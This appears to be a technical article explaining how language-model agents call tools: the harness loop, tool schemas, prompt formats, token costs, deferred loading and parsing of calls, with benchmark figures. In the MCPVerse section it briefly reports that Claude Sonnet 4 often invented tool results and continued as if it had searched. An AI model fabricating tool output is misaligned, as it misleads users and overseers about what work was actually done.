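# Multi-turn tool use by language models: describing tools in the prompt, deciding when to search, and common failures

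## How a question-answering agent with a search tool works

A language model only takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a web page, and what it can recall comes from training data that ends at some date. A question-answering agent with a search tool works around both limits by pairing the model with a program that can run searches. When the model writes a search request, the program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then either requests another search or answers the question.

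That program is usually called the *harness*. A *tool* is any function outside the model, such as a search engine or a calculator, that the model can call through the harness. The harness gives the model a *tool definition* for each tool, a short text that states the tool's name, purpose and arguments. To search, the model writes a *tool call*, which names the tool and supplies the arguments in a format the harness can recognise. The text that comes back is the *tool result*.

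### The loop

In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, the basic rule is that the model "never runs anything on its own". Everything else follows from that:

1. The harness sends the model the tool definitions and the user's question.
2. The model replies. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness reads off the tool's name and the arguments.
3. The harness runs the search.
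4. The harness sends a new request containing everything so far, with the tool result at the end.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model sends a reply with no call in it.

According to OpenAI's developer guide, the application sends back the tool definition, the original prompt, the model's call and the output in step 4. The model keeps no memory between requests, so its only record of what it has already tried is the text it receives, called its *context*. That text gets longer with every search.

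*Tool Use and Function Calling*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, writes the whole loop in fewer than a dozen lines of code. That loop ends only when the model replies without calling a tool, so a model that kept calling the search tool would run forever. Working harnesses add limits. For example, the software kit described in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lets developers control which tools an agent may use and how much it may spend. Anthropic also runs some searches on its own servers, where a single request can trigger several searches before the developer sees any output. Anthropic caps that loop too. When the loop reaches the cap, the developer gets an unfinished reply and can send it back to continue the work.

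A reply without a tool call usually contains the answer, but the model may instead have refused or reached a length limit. A harness that treats every such reply as an answer will sometimes give the user text that stops mid-sentence.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose someone asks in which year the architect of the Tarn Street Library died. The library and its architect are fictional, so no model can have read about them. This is a *two-hop* question because the agent must answer one question (who was the architect?) before it can ask a second (when did she die?). A successful attempt might go like this.

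1. The harness sends the prompt. It describes one tool, `search`, which takes a `query` and returns short extracts from web pages. It asks for the answer alone, with no explanation, and ends with the question.
2. The model writes a call to `search` with the query "Tarn Street Library architect".
3. The harness runs the search and adds the result: "Tarn Street Library opened in 1911 to a design by Edith Marlowe."
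4. The model writes a second call, with the query "Edith Marlowe architect died".
5. The harness adds two extracts. One reads "Edith Marlowe (1868–1943), architect", the other "Edith Marlowe (1901–1977), novelist".
6. The model writes "1943". The harness finds no call in the reply and passes it on to the user.

The full record of such an attempt is a *trajectory*. A *round* is one model message with one or more calls, together with their results. This trajectory has two rounds. It also contains three decisions, and most work on search agents concerns one or another of them.

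At step 2 the model had to decide whether to search. Without a search, it could only have guessed about the invented library. For the Sydney Opera House, a model may well be able to give both the architect and the date from its training, so a search would only add delay and expense. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the company's models make this choice on each turn by default. They tend to call a tool when its description fits the request and the answer is not yet in the context, and to reply directly when the relevant knowledge is stable.

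The agent also has to decide **what to ask**. The second query contains a name that isn't in the user's question, so the agent could write it only after seeing the first result. A single search on the full question would probably have found the library's page and nothing about Marlowe's death. Wording also matters, because without "architect" in the second query, the search engine might have returned only pages about the novelist.

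The last decision is **when to stop**. After step 3, the model could have guessed Marlowe's dates and answered. That would have been *under-search*, answering before it had the evidence it needed. After step 5, it could have searched a third time to confirm a date it already had, which would have been *over-search*. A model that stops at the right moment can still answer wrongly, since a careless reading of the two extracts gives 1977.

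The basic loop has no separate component for any of these three decisions. The model expresses each one in the next piece of text it writes, and the harness can detect only whether that text contains a call. Changing how the decisions are made requires changing the prompt, the harness's limits or the model itself, or adding something to the loop.

### Two meanings of "multi-turn"

People use "multi-turn" both for many rounds on one question and for many user messages in one conversation. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for training models to search, uses "multi-turn search interactions" in the first sense. Lambert uses "multi-turn tool-use" in much the same way. The library trajectory is also multi-turn in this sense, although the user wrote only once.

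Tests of tool calling often use "multi-turn" to describe extended conversations. LLM Stats' *BFCL-v3*, a summary of version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, uses the term for conversations in which a model has to keep track of earlier messages while it books travel or manages files. It uses "multi-step" for several calls within one request.

The message formats add to the confusion. In Anthropic's format, the harness returns tool results in a message labeled as the user's, so a log of the library question would show three user messages, only one of which the user wrote. Remembering that a customer changed her travel dates four messages ago is a very different skill from working out that a second search is needed, so a score for one is weak evidence about the other.

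### HotpotQA and exact match

Many experiments on search agents use the 112,779 questions in *HotpotQA* (2018). Yang, Qi and colleagues collected them by showing paid online workers two paragraphs from Wikipedia and asking for a question that required both. One of their examples is "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" To answer it, a reader must first identify the singer as Thom Yorke, whom Yang, Qi and colleagues call the *bridge entity*, and then find his birthday.

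Some questions don't follow this pattern. Yang and colleagues sorted 100 of the test questions by hand and found that 42% needed a bridge entity before the second step could begin. Another 27% compared two things, as in "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" Such a question gives both names, so an agent could send both searches at once. About 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs.

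The usual score is *exact match*, the share of answers identical to the reference answer after simple text clean-up. The definition in *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier set of reading questions, ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Current practice, as in *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), also ignores capital letters and extra spaces. Papers often also report F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "in 1943" and the agent answers "1943", the exact-match score is 0. Precision is 1 because all of the answer's words are in the reference, and recall is 0.5 because half of the reference's words are in the answer, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

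Mismatches like this occur in practice. *Causal Memory Policy* reports that some reference answers began with prepositions that otherwise correct responses left out. Even people reached only 77.0% exact match on the *SQuAD* test set, mostly because they included or dropped words that didn't change the meaning.

Search can change how a model words its answer, causing more correct answers to fail exact match. In *Decoupling Search from Reasoning*, Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) told Gemini 2.5 Flash to give only the answer and asked whether the Asante Traditional Buildings or Gulangyu is larger. Without search, the model wrote "Gulangyu", which counted as correct. With Google's built-in search, it wrote "Gulangyu is larger" and added an explanation, which counted as wrong. In one run of Claude Sonnet 4 with built-in search, 62.3% of the answers that failed exact match contained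 the right answer.

Some researchers therefore use a second model as a *judge* of whether an answer is right, which can give a very different score. In *MAGE* (2026), one set of HotpotQA answers from the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 84.5 with a judge and 41.5 on exact match. Prompting with eight worked examples produced terser answers, which lowered the judge's score to 78.5 and raised exact match to 55.5, so the two measures rank the methods differently. However, *Causal Memory Policy* omits judge scores because the judging protocol marked between 11% and 65% of abstentions (replies that decline to answer) as correct, depending on the method under test. Rescoring the same 50 outputs twenty times also gave accuracies from 0.30 to 0.38. Exact match is repeatable, but it is much more useful for comparing two versions of an agent that word their answers similarly than for measuring how often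 an agent is right.

HotpotQA shows why one search is often not enough. Yang and colleagues tested a reading model of the time in two settings. When it received ten paragraphs, including the two correct ones, it scored 43.4% on bridge questions and 48.6% on comparison questions. When it had to rely on a single keyword search of Wikipedia, using the question as the query, its scores fell to 19.8% on bridge questions and 43.9% on comparison questions. Yang and colleagues' explanation for the smaller drop is that a comparison question usually names both of the things to look up.

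HotpotQA is old by now, though, and models have memorized much of it. Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu (2026), in *GRASP*, call it "increasingly viewed as a near-solved dataset". In their tests, Gemini 3 Flash reached 39.5% exact match with no documents and 57.2% after a single retrieval pass. Three systems that searched repeatedly scored between 55.7% and 67.8%, so the weakest did slightly worse than the single pass. Aboah Boateng and colleagues found no benefit from built-in search for GPT-4o (38.1% without, 37.6% with), while Claude Sonnet 4 gained about ten points from one external search service and nothing from its built-in one. An agent's HotpotQA score is hard to interpret unless the same model's score without search is also reported.

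### Where the design came from

The pattern of reasoning in writing, acting, reading the result and reasoning again goes back to *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues. Without further training, they prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google model, with six handwritten trajectories to imitate. Each trajectory alternated thoughts, actions and observations. A thought was a sentence or two of free-form reasoning that had no effect outside the model but stayed in the context for later steps. An action either fetched the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, found the next sentence on that page containing a given phrase, or finished the task with an answer.

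On HotpotQA, ReAct scored 27.4% on exact match, slightly above the 25.7% scored when the thoughts were removed from the prompt examples, but below the 29.4% for reasoning without search. The best result, 35.1%, came from giving ReAct seven steps and, if it had no answer by then, taking a majority vote among 21 reasoning-only attempts. Yao and colleagues also examined 50 of ReAct's failures. They attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thought and action, and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. In another 29%, the answer was right but its wording didn't match the reference answer.

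*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success to close similarity between the task and the examples in the prompt, and finds no benefit from interleaving reasoning with actions. The evidence comes from planning tasks such as a text-based household game, so the findings may not apply to search.

Commercial function calling followed in 2023, when OpenAI let developers describe functions to its models and receive structured calls in return; other companies soon offered the same. WebGPT had already learned to browse the web in 2021 from human demonstrations and feedback, and Toolformer had learned when to call tools from example calls, but *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) notes that good demonstrations are difficult to produce in quantity. In March 2025, *Search-R1*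 and *ReSearch* (2025) both trained models to search without demonstrations. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces whatever earned a reward, and they based the reward on the final result. In *Search-R1*, the reward for factual questions was exact match, so a correct answer worded differently from the reference answer received no reward.

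## Describing the tools in the prompt

In the library example, one sentence was enough to describe `search`. Working harnesses start from something more formal, because programs have to read the description as well as the model. Most use JSON Schema, a standard notation for stating what a piece of structured data must contain. A definition of `search` might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "search",
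  "description": "Search the web. Returns up to five short extracts, each with the title of its page. Does not open whole pages.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Keywords, e.g. Edith Marlowe architect died"
      },
      "source": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["web", "news"],
        "description": "Which index to search. Default: web"
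      }
    },
    "required": ["query"]
  }
}
```

The schema under `parameters` gives each argument a type. The `query` argument can be any text, while `enum` restricts `source` to two values. Every call must include the arguments listed under `required`. The model may leave out `source` because it isn't listed there. OpenAI calls this block `parameters`, and Anthropic calls it `input_schema`.

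Developers don't have to write the schema by hand. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide to a library for running open models, shows how the library builds a schema from a Python function. The library reads the function's name, its argument types and the comment that documents it, and ignores the code inside. The model doesn't see that code either, so if the description specified five extracts and the code returned ten, the model's only evidence of the mismatch would be the results.

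### From schema to prompt text

A model reads one continuous text, so the schema has to become part of that text. Open models come with a script, the *chat template*, that does this. The harness passes the messages and tool definitions to the template, which inserts the definitions near the start, wraps each message in markers that show who wrote it, and adds a final marker that opens the model's reply.

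Templates differ in how they write the definitions. The Hermes models, a family of open models from Nous Research, keep them as JSON. The system message (the opening message, which holds general instructions) announces that function signatures follow, and the definitions then stand between an opening and a closing tag labeled "tools". With the longer parts cut, the line for `search` is:

```json
{"type": "function", "function": {"name": "search", "description": "Search the web. ...", "parameters": {...}}}
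```

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models use nearly the same layout. OpenAI took a different route with Harmony, the format for its open-weight gpt-oss models. The software package that OpenAI (2025) published for it writes each tool as a declaration in the style of TypeScript, a programming language, and places the list in a "developer" message after the developer's own instructions. The same search tool becomes:

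```typescript
namespace functions {

// Search the web. Returns up to five short extracts, each with
// the title of its page. Does not open whole pages.
type search = (_: {
// Keywords, e.g. Edith Marlowe architect died
query: string,
// Which index to search.
source?: "web" | "news", // default: web
}) => any;

} // namespace functions
```

Here the descriptions are written as comments, a question mark shows that `source` is optional, and a vertical bar separates its two permitted values. The JSON version contains the same information, but a model trained on one layout may perform poorly with the other. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss "will not work correctly" without the Harmony format.

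A model can do little with a tool list until it has been trained on examples. In *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained several small models on a set of Hermes-style examples. This training raised the accuracy of the base version of Qwen3-1.7B from 0.6% to 40.7% on single-turn tests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 87.9%. The examples taught the model to write calls as well as to read tool definitions, so better reading alone doesn't explain the gain.

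With a commercial API, the developer sends tool schemas, and the company's servers format them into the longer prompt that the model reads. Anthropic publishes the outline of the system prompt that its API builds. The prompt starts with a statement that the model has tools for answering the user's question, followed by formatting instructions, the tool definitions in JSON Schema, the developer's own system prompt, and the tool configuration. OpenAI states that it injects functions into the system message "in a syntax the model has been trained on".

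### Pasting definitions into an ordinary prompt

A developer can also skip this machinery by pasting the definitions into a normal system prompt and asking the model to reply with JSON. *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had to do this for some models because their APIs didn't accept as many tools as its benchmark uses. The benchmark has 250 tasks, such as looking up flight schedules or editing files, and 552 working tools from 65 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting tools to models. GPT-4o and GPT-5, for example, accepted at most 128 tools. The prompt for these models describes the model as an expert in composing functions, asks for a list of calls in JSON, forbids it to make up results, and ends with the definitions inside "tools" tags.

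To see how much the workaround hurt performance, they also tested it on models that could take the definitions in the normal way. The figures are the percentages of tasks completed, first with only the tools each task needed and then with more than 220 tools.

| Model | Few tools, native | Few tools, pasted | 220+ tools, native | 220+ tools, pasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3 | 35.6 | 62.4 | 15.1 |
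| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 56.6 | 55.1 | 52.1 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8 | 49.7 | 53.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27.7 | 28.9 | 18.9 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 68.1 | 68.3 | not possible | 23.4 |

With few tools, pasting tool descriptions into the prompt made little difference to most models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which often invented tool results and continued as if it had searched. Lei and colleagues put its fabrication rate above 70%, which they attribute to the pasted format being too different from the one Anthropic used in training. With 220 tools, the larger DeepSeek and Qwen models lost between 11 and 15 points. GPT-5 fell from 68.3 to 23.4, but there is no native score for the long list, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from pasting and how much from the extra tools.

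All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may adapt better to an unfamiliar layout. Still, pasting the tool list into the prompt gained a few points at best and lost 47 at worst, so it makes sense mainly when the API can't accept the list.

### Where to put an instruction

Even with native definitions, the developer has to decide whether to put a rule such as "use the news index only for events of the past month" in the system prompt or in the description of `source`.

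In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) tested whether the placement of definitions affects how well models classify text. Ten model configurations sorted 48 short workplace messages into four categories, such as "conclusion first, then the reason". The categories had made-up names like "tomil" and "varek", so models needed the definitions to sort the messages correctly. Lin put identical definitions in the system prompt, the user's message or the description field of the output's JSON Schema, and ran each version five times.

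For GPT-4.1, accuracy was 89.6% with the definitions in the system prompt, 77.1% in the schema and 74.6% in the user's message. GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off showed the same order, with 91.3%, 80.0% and 68.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well with the system prompt and the schema, and GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all three places. The test used 48 messages, so GPT-4.1's 12.5-point gap between the system prompt and the schema amounts to six messages. The repeats gave nearly the same scores, but they reused those 48 messages, so they can't show whether the gap would hold for other messages.

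The second experiment produced larger effects. Lin left the correct definitions in the system prompt but shuffled those in the schema, so each category had another category's definition. GPT-5.5 without reasoning fell from 100% to 73.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5% to 7.1%, far below the 25% that guessing would give, so it must have been following the wrong definitions much of the time. GPT-4.1 lost only 2.9 points.

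None of these models was calling a tool, and when Lin tried outputs with several fields, placement had no reliable effect. The conflict test is still relevant to agents because tool definitions use the same description fields, and teams often edit them separately from the system prompt. If someone updates the rule about the news index in one place and forgets the other, some models will follow the outdated version, so it is safer to state each rule only once.

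Lin also found that adding a field for written reasoning before the label helped more than moving the definitions did. With the definitions still in the schema, the added field raised the score of GPT-5.4 without reasoning from 80.0% to 100% and that of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 53.8% to 77.5%.

More instructions don't always help. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a set of safety tests for language models, gave 17 models user requests and a tool definition in each provider's own format. Some requests left out a required value, and others needed a conversion, such as pounds to kilograms. Half of the samples also included a system prompt that named the tool, specified the formats for dates and times, mentioned conversions, and told the model it could refuse or ask if information was missing.

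GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse with this advice on the public part of the test, although it sounds sensible. On the full set, which includes unpublished samples, more models showed significant differences, some better and some worse. Le Jeune and colleagues don't explain the drops. Permission to refuse may have made some models hold back calls they should have made, but the test changed several things at once, so it can't show whether that was the cause. A developer who adds general advice about tools to a system prompt should run the agent with and without it.

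### What makes a description usable

OpenAI suggests considering whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the text that the model gets. If not, the answers to the intern's questions belong in the prompt. For example, if the description of `search` is only "Searches the web", an intern might ask whether to enter keywords or a full question, how many results come back, and whether each result is a whole page or an extract.

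Anthropic similarly advises describing what the tool does, when to use it, what it returns and what each argument means. It is easy to leave out what the tool returns, since the schema has no obvious place for it. The Harmony declaration above, for example, gives the result's type only as `any`. Hugging Face's library accepts a separate note on what a function returns, but most models won't use it. If the model needs to know that extracts can end mid-sentence, the main description should include that.

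A good schema can also rule out mistakes. OpenAI's example is a function `toggle_light(on, off)` with two true-or-false arguments, which lets the model ask for a light to be on and off at the same time. Using one argument with two permitted values prevents this. OpenAI also advises developers not to ask the model for anything the harness already knows. If the harness knows which order a customer wants refunded, the refund function doesn't need an order number, and the model can't supply the wrong one. If the model always calls two functions one after the other, the developer can merge them.

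Anthropic lets developers attach sample inputs to a tool definition and recommends them for complicated arguments. OpenAI also recommends examples, especially for recurring failures, but warns that they may make reasoning models perform worse.

Tool names also carry information. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi et al., 2025) measured how much by renaming every function to something like "func_12" and replacing the argument names. The benchmark turns questions about databases into tool-calling tasks and has three versions. In one, each tool has its own detailed description, and the agents' results fell by only about 3%. In the other two, the tools are more generic and harder to understand from their descriptions, and agents went from completing at most 17% of the tasks to almost none. A thorough description can apparently make up for a bad name. When two tools do similar things, though, a clear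 name takes little effort, and Anthropic recommends starting it with the service, as in `github_list_prs` or `slack_send_message`.

### What the definitions cost

The model's provider charges for definitions as input, and the harness sends them again with every request. Anthropic also adds a fixed block of text whenever a request includes at least one tool. For Claude Opus 5.5, that block is 286 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Suppose an agent has 40 tools and each definition takes 150 tokens, roughly the length of the one for `search`. Each request then carries

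286 + 40 × 150 = 6,286 tokens

before the question, the conversation or any search result. Over ten rounds this comes to 62,860 tokens, and the request that produces the final answer adds another 6,286.

The figure of 150 tokens per tool is an assumption, and it is low for many real tools. Anthropic estimates 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for 50 tools, or 200 to 400 each. The 552 tools in *MCPVerse* take about 147,000 tokens, or 266 each. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a setup in which 58 tools used around 55,000 tokens, or almost 950 each. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a company with 120 tools at 395 tokens each and a conversation of 30 turns. Sending every definition on every turn would take about 1.42 million tokens in total.

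With caching, if the start of a prompt hasn't changed since the last request, the provider can reuse its earlier processing and charge less for that part. But the tool definitions still take up room in the context. An agent with a 200,000-token context and all of the *MCPVerse* tools would have about 53,000 tokens left for everything else.

Tool definitions add few tokens to the prompt of a question-answering agent with one search tool. The definitions and the fixed block total 436 tokens per request, and a single page of search results can easily be longer. The added tokens become a serious problem when the same agent also handles mail, calendars, customer records and code.

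### How many tools a model can handle

OpenAI recommends giving the model fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn to improve accuracy and reduce cost, though it calls this "just a soft suggestion" and tells developers to test different numbers. Anthropic reports that models choose tools less accurately once more than 30 to 50 are loaded.

*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) lists several earlier studies in which accuracy fell as the catalogue grew or as researchers added tools with similar meanings. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that growing a library of scientific functions from 100 to 500 didn't reliably help, and in some setups it lowered accuracy. The paper describes how similar tools cause trouble, such as when calculators for the same quantity with slightly different assumptions crowd the right one out of the search results. If similar calculators appear in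 the prompt together, the model has to tell them apart by small differences in their definitions.

The results in *MCPVerse* are more mixed. Giving models more than 220 tools instead of only the few they needed lowered most models' scores, but Qwen3-235B-2507 rose from 44.8% to 53.2% and GLM-4.5 from 55.0% to 59.1%. Lei and colleagues think that capable models used the extra tools as alternatives when their first choice failed. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 passed the wrong type of value to a data tool and got an authorization error. It gave up when it had only the necessary tools, but with the larger set it switched to a general tool for fetching web pages and finished the task. Loading all 550 or so tools removed the advantage, with Claude Sonnet 4 dropping to 44.2% and Qwen3-235B-2507 to 31.6%.

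*TRACER* (2026) tests newer models with a method that picks a small set of tools for each step, based on what the agent has done so far. The experiment supplied the correct earlier steps and checked only whether the model chose the right next tool. On the main benchmark, GPT-5.4 was 4.7 points more accurate with 5 selected tools than with all 128. Two of the other three models also improved, and Grok-4 was level. On a set of banking tasks, however, GPT-5.4 did at least 3.4 points better with the full list than with any version of the method, and Grok-4 did at least 2.1 points better. These are modest differences for a list 25 times as long, so current models seem to handle long lists fairly well. A selection step that leaves out the right tool can do as much harm as a list full of unneeded ones.

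The number of tools also doesn't show how hard each one is to use. The three versions of *Live API-Bench* illustrate this. In the first, the agent has only seven general tools, such as "filter" and "sort", and must combine them. In the second, it has about 49 narrower tools per question. In the third, it has about 125, but a single call to the right one answers the question. As an agent, GPT-4o completed 15%, 12% and 50% of the tasks, respectively. The longest list gave the best result because each task needed only one step. When Elder and colleagues cut the third version's list by 90%, leaving roughly a dozen tools that always included the correct one, GPT-4o still completed only 71% of the tasks.

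This complicates Anthropic's advice to merge related tools, such as `create_pr`, `review_pr` and `merge_pr`, into one with an `action` argument. Merging shortens the list, and the model no longer has to choose between similar tool names. But it still has to choose the right action as an argument, and the seven-tool version shows that models can get arguments wrong too.

### Loading definitions only when needed

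*Tool search*, also called deferred loading, keeps most definitions out of the prompt until the model looks for them. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* and its Chinese edition describe the sequence:

1. The developer sends all the definitions and marks those that can wait with `defer_loading`. At least one tool, usually the search tool itself, must stay unmarked.
2. The API puts only the unmarked tools into the model's context.
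3. When the model needs something else, it calls the search tool with a query.
4. The API returns the matching tools, five at most by default, and expands them into full definitions.
5. The model picks one and calls it as usual.

In the example with 40 tools, assume that the search tool also takes 150 tokens and that one search finds every tool the agent needs. The first request contains 436 tokens of tool text. Each of the ten working rounds contains 1,186, because the search has added five definitions to the context. The total is 12,296 tokens instead of 62,860, plus a little for the search itself.

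OpenAI offers a similar feature for GPT-5.4 and later models. The feature adds newly found definitions at the end of the context, so the earlier text stays the same and the cache remains valid. OpenAI also lets developers group tools into *namespaces*, such as one for billing and one for shipping. It recommends a short description for each namespace, which helps the model decide what to load, and detailed guidance in each function, which the model reads after loading it.

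Coding agents often connect to many services, and they have quickly adopted the practice of loading tool definitions on demand. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven such agents, found that Claude Code initially loads only a core subset of its 43 tools. OpenAI's Codex ranks deferred tools with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. An agent called Hermes defers tools from outside services only when their definitions would fill more than 10% of the context. In the agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), MCP tool definitions had used up 40% of the context budget before the user's first message. Loading them on demand cut this to under 5%.

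Deferring a tool adds a round the first time the model uses it, so Anthropic considers it faster to load all the tools at once when there are fewer than about ten. In very long conversations, Anthropic's software may compress the early messages and drop tools that the model had already found, so the model has to search for them again.

The search can also miss relevant tools. Anthropic's version matches either text patterns or keywords, so a query for "invoice" may not find a tool whose definition mentions only "billing". A vague description therefore makes a tool harder to find as well as harder to use.

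There is little evidence on how tool search affects accuracy. According to *GPT-5.4 Computer Use and Tool Search in Codex CLI* (2026), a blog post, OpenAI tested it on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers and used 47% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Lei and colleagues got mixed results with a simpler method. They had each model describe the servers it wanted, then loaded the five closest matches. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus completed 39.8% of the tasks this way, compared with 52.1% when more than 220 tools were loaded. GPT-5 improved from 23.4% with pasted definitions to 45.0% with this method. Their method chose the servers at the start, whereas a model with a tool search function can try another query if the first finds nothing useful.

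## Writing and reading tool calls

The model has to write tool calls that the harness can recognise and run. Developers who use a commercial API receive these calls as JSON, which *Notation Matters* (2026) describes as "the universal exchange format" for agents, but the model may write them in a quite different format. Each format has its own weak points.

### Four ways to write the same search

Suppose the agent in the library example searches for the architect's name as an exact phrase. The query is then `"Edith Marlowe" architect died`, quotation marks included. Many open models write such a call as a JSON object between two tags. Tag names differ from model to model, so the one here is a stand-in:

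```text
<call>
{"name": "search", "arguments": {"query": "\"Edith Marlowe\" architect died"}}
</call>
```

This format follows the schema closely. It distinguishes numbers from text, it can hold lists and objects inside other objects, and most programming languages can read it. However, *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?* (2026) points out that one missing comma or quotation mark can make the whole object invalid. The example uses backslashes because a plain quotation mark would end the query early. The risk is greater with long strings. If a tool takes a whole program as its argument, the model has to write `\n` for every line break and put a backslash before every quotation mark.

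Other models put each argument between its own tags, in a style that resembles XML:

```text
<function name="search">
<parameter name="query">"Edith Marlowe" architect died</parameter>
</function>
```

Anthropic uses a mixed format, in which Claude writes text and numbers as they are and uses JSON only for lists and objects, so a query is written just as it should reach the search engine. Anthropic's software reads the output with regular expressions (text patterns), so the output doesn't have to be valid XML and most escaping is unnecessary. However, an argument that contains the closing tag causes a problem. The software also doesn't strip spaces from text arguments. The tags don't distinguish the number 5 from the text "5", so the harness has to look up the type in the schema.

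The prompt that Jin and colleagues wrote for Search-R1 uses something much simpler:

```text
<search> "Edith Marlowe" architect died </search>
```

The format has no tool name, argument name or brackets for the model to get wrong, and one sentence in the prompt is enough to explain it. But it only works for one tool with one argument, so it has no place for the `source` argument from the earlier definition.

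The last option is a line of program code:

```python
search(query='"Edith Marlowe" architect died')
```

A model that writes its tool calls as code can call a tool in a loop, or store a result in a variable and pass it to another tool. But a syntax error anywhere can stop the whole script. The harness must also run the script in a sandbox, because code can do much more than call the permitted tools.

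For long text inputs, OpenAI offers *custom tools*, which accept any string, so the model can write a Python program without wrapping it in JSON. The developer can also attach a grammar that restricts the text, for example to dates in a particular format.

### From the model's text to a result

The harness must first detect that a reply contains a call. Commercial APIs do this for the developer. OpenAI returns an item labeled `function_call`, and Anthropic returns a `tool_use` block, sometimes after a sentence such as "I'll help you check the current weather". With an open model, the software that runs the model has to find the call in the text, and it may support only some of the formats the model uses.

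*AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, reports that 64 of one model's attempts ended because the harness found no call in the reply. In 60 of them, the model had written a call, but in XML-style tags that the installed version of Ollama, a program for running open models, didn't recognise. Many of these calls also broke off after the tool name or the first argument. The other four replies were JSON arguments without a tool name. The same model had written recognisable calls in 202 of its 277 replies, so a developer who tried it on a few questions might have noticed nothing wrong. *AGIBenchmark* treats this model's results mainly as a measure of how well its format matched the software.

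The harness also has to stop the model at the end of the call, or the model may go on to make up a result. In Search-R1, the harness stops generation at the closing search tag, runs the query, and inserts the results between two "information" tags. If it finds neither a complete search nor a complete answer, it adds the text "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and lets the model continue.

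The next job is to parse the call, which means turning its text into a tool name and a set of arguments. *PDE-Agents* (2026), a system for engineering simulations, ran into different problems with different models. Qwen2.5-Coder put its JSON calls in the ordinary text of the reply instead of the field meant for calls. The harness therefore tries four things in order:

1. It parses the whole reply as JSON.
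2. It looks for JSON inside a markdown code fence, the pair of triple backticks that marks a block of code.
3. It takes the first stretch of text between curly brackets.
4. It tries to repair JSON that breaks off, for example by adding the missing brackets.

Another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, sometimes encoded its arguments twice, so the harness received a string containing JSON where it expected an object. Llama 4 Scout needed no special handling. Repairs like these fix many calls, but the fourth requires some caution. If a query breaks off after "Edith", closing the quotation mark and brackets produces a valid call with an incomplete query, which searches for the wrong thing.

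A harness should then compare the parsed call with the tool definition. *ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a harness that checks the format, the tool's name, the argument names and the argument types. The harness runs the call if it finds no error. Otherwise it sends the model a correction, such as a list of the available tools.

Finally, the harness runs the tool and returns the result under the call's identifier. In OpenAI's format, the call and its result look like this:

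```json
[
  {
    "type": "function_call",
    "call_id": "call_1",
    "name": "search",
    "arguments": "{\"query\": \"\\\"Edith Marlowe\\\" architect died\"}"
  },
  {
    "type": "function_call_output",
    "call_id": "call_1",
    "output": "Edith Marlowe (1868–1943), architect ..."
  }
]
```

The arguments arrive as a JSON string inside a JSON object, which is why they contain extra backslashes. The harness has to parse that string separately. OpenAI lets the developer choose the format of the tool's output, which can be plain text, JSON or an error code. With reasoning models, the harness must also send back any reasoning items that came with the call.

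### Several calls in one message

For a comparison question, such as the HotpotQA one about Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, the model can put two searches in one message as *parallel calls*, which the harness can run at the same time. Each result needs its call's identifier because the searches may finish in either order, and a result without one could be matched to the wrong player.

OpenAI advises developers to assume that any reply may contain several calls. A harness that reads only the first call would drop the search for Bryant. Setting `parallel_tool_calls` to false limits the model to one call per message, but searching for the second player then takes an extra round.

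Parallel calls don't suit the library question, since the model would have to guess the architect to send both searches at once.

Models also get the number of calls wrong. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, cites a result from the multiple-call category of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Models using native function calling made about 77.5 such errors on average, compared with 21 for models prompted to write calls as text. In *MCPVerse*, however, several models did better with native calling than with tool definitions pasted into the prompt, so neither approach is always more reliable.

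### JSON against code

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, August 2026) compared JSON calls with calls written as Python code. It tested 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models on 309 questions from version 4 of the Berkeley leaderboard. A model got a question right only if it made every required call with the right arguments. In the code version, the model wrote one script containing all its calls, which the harness then ran.

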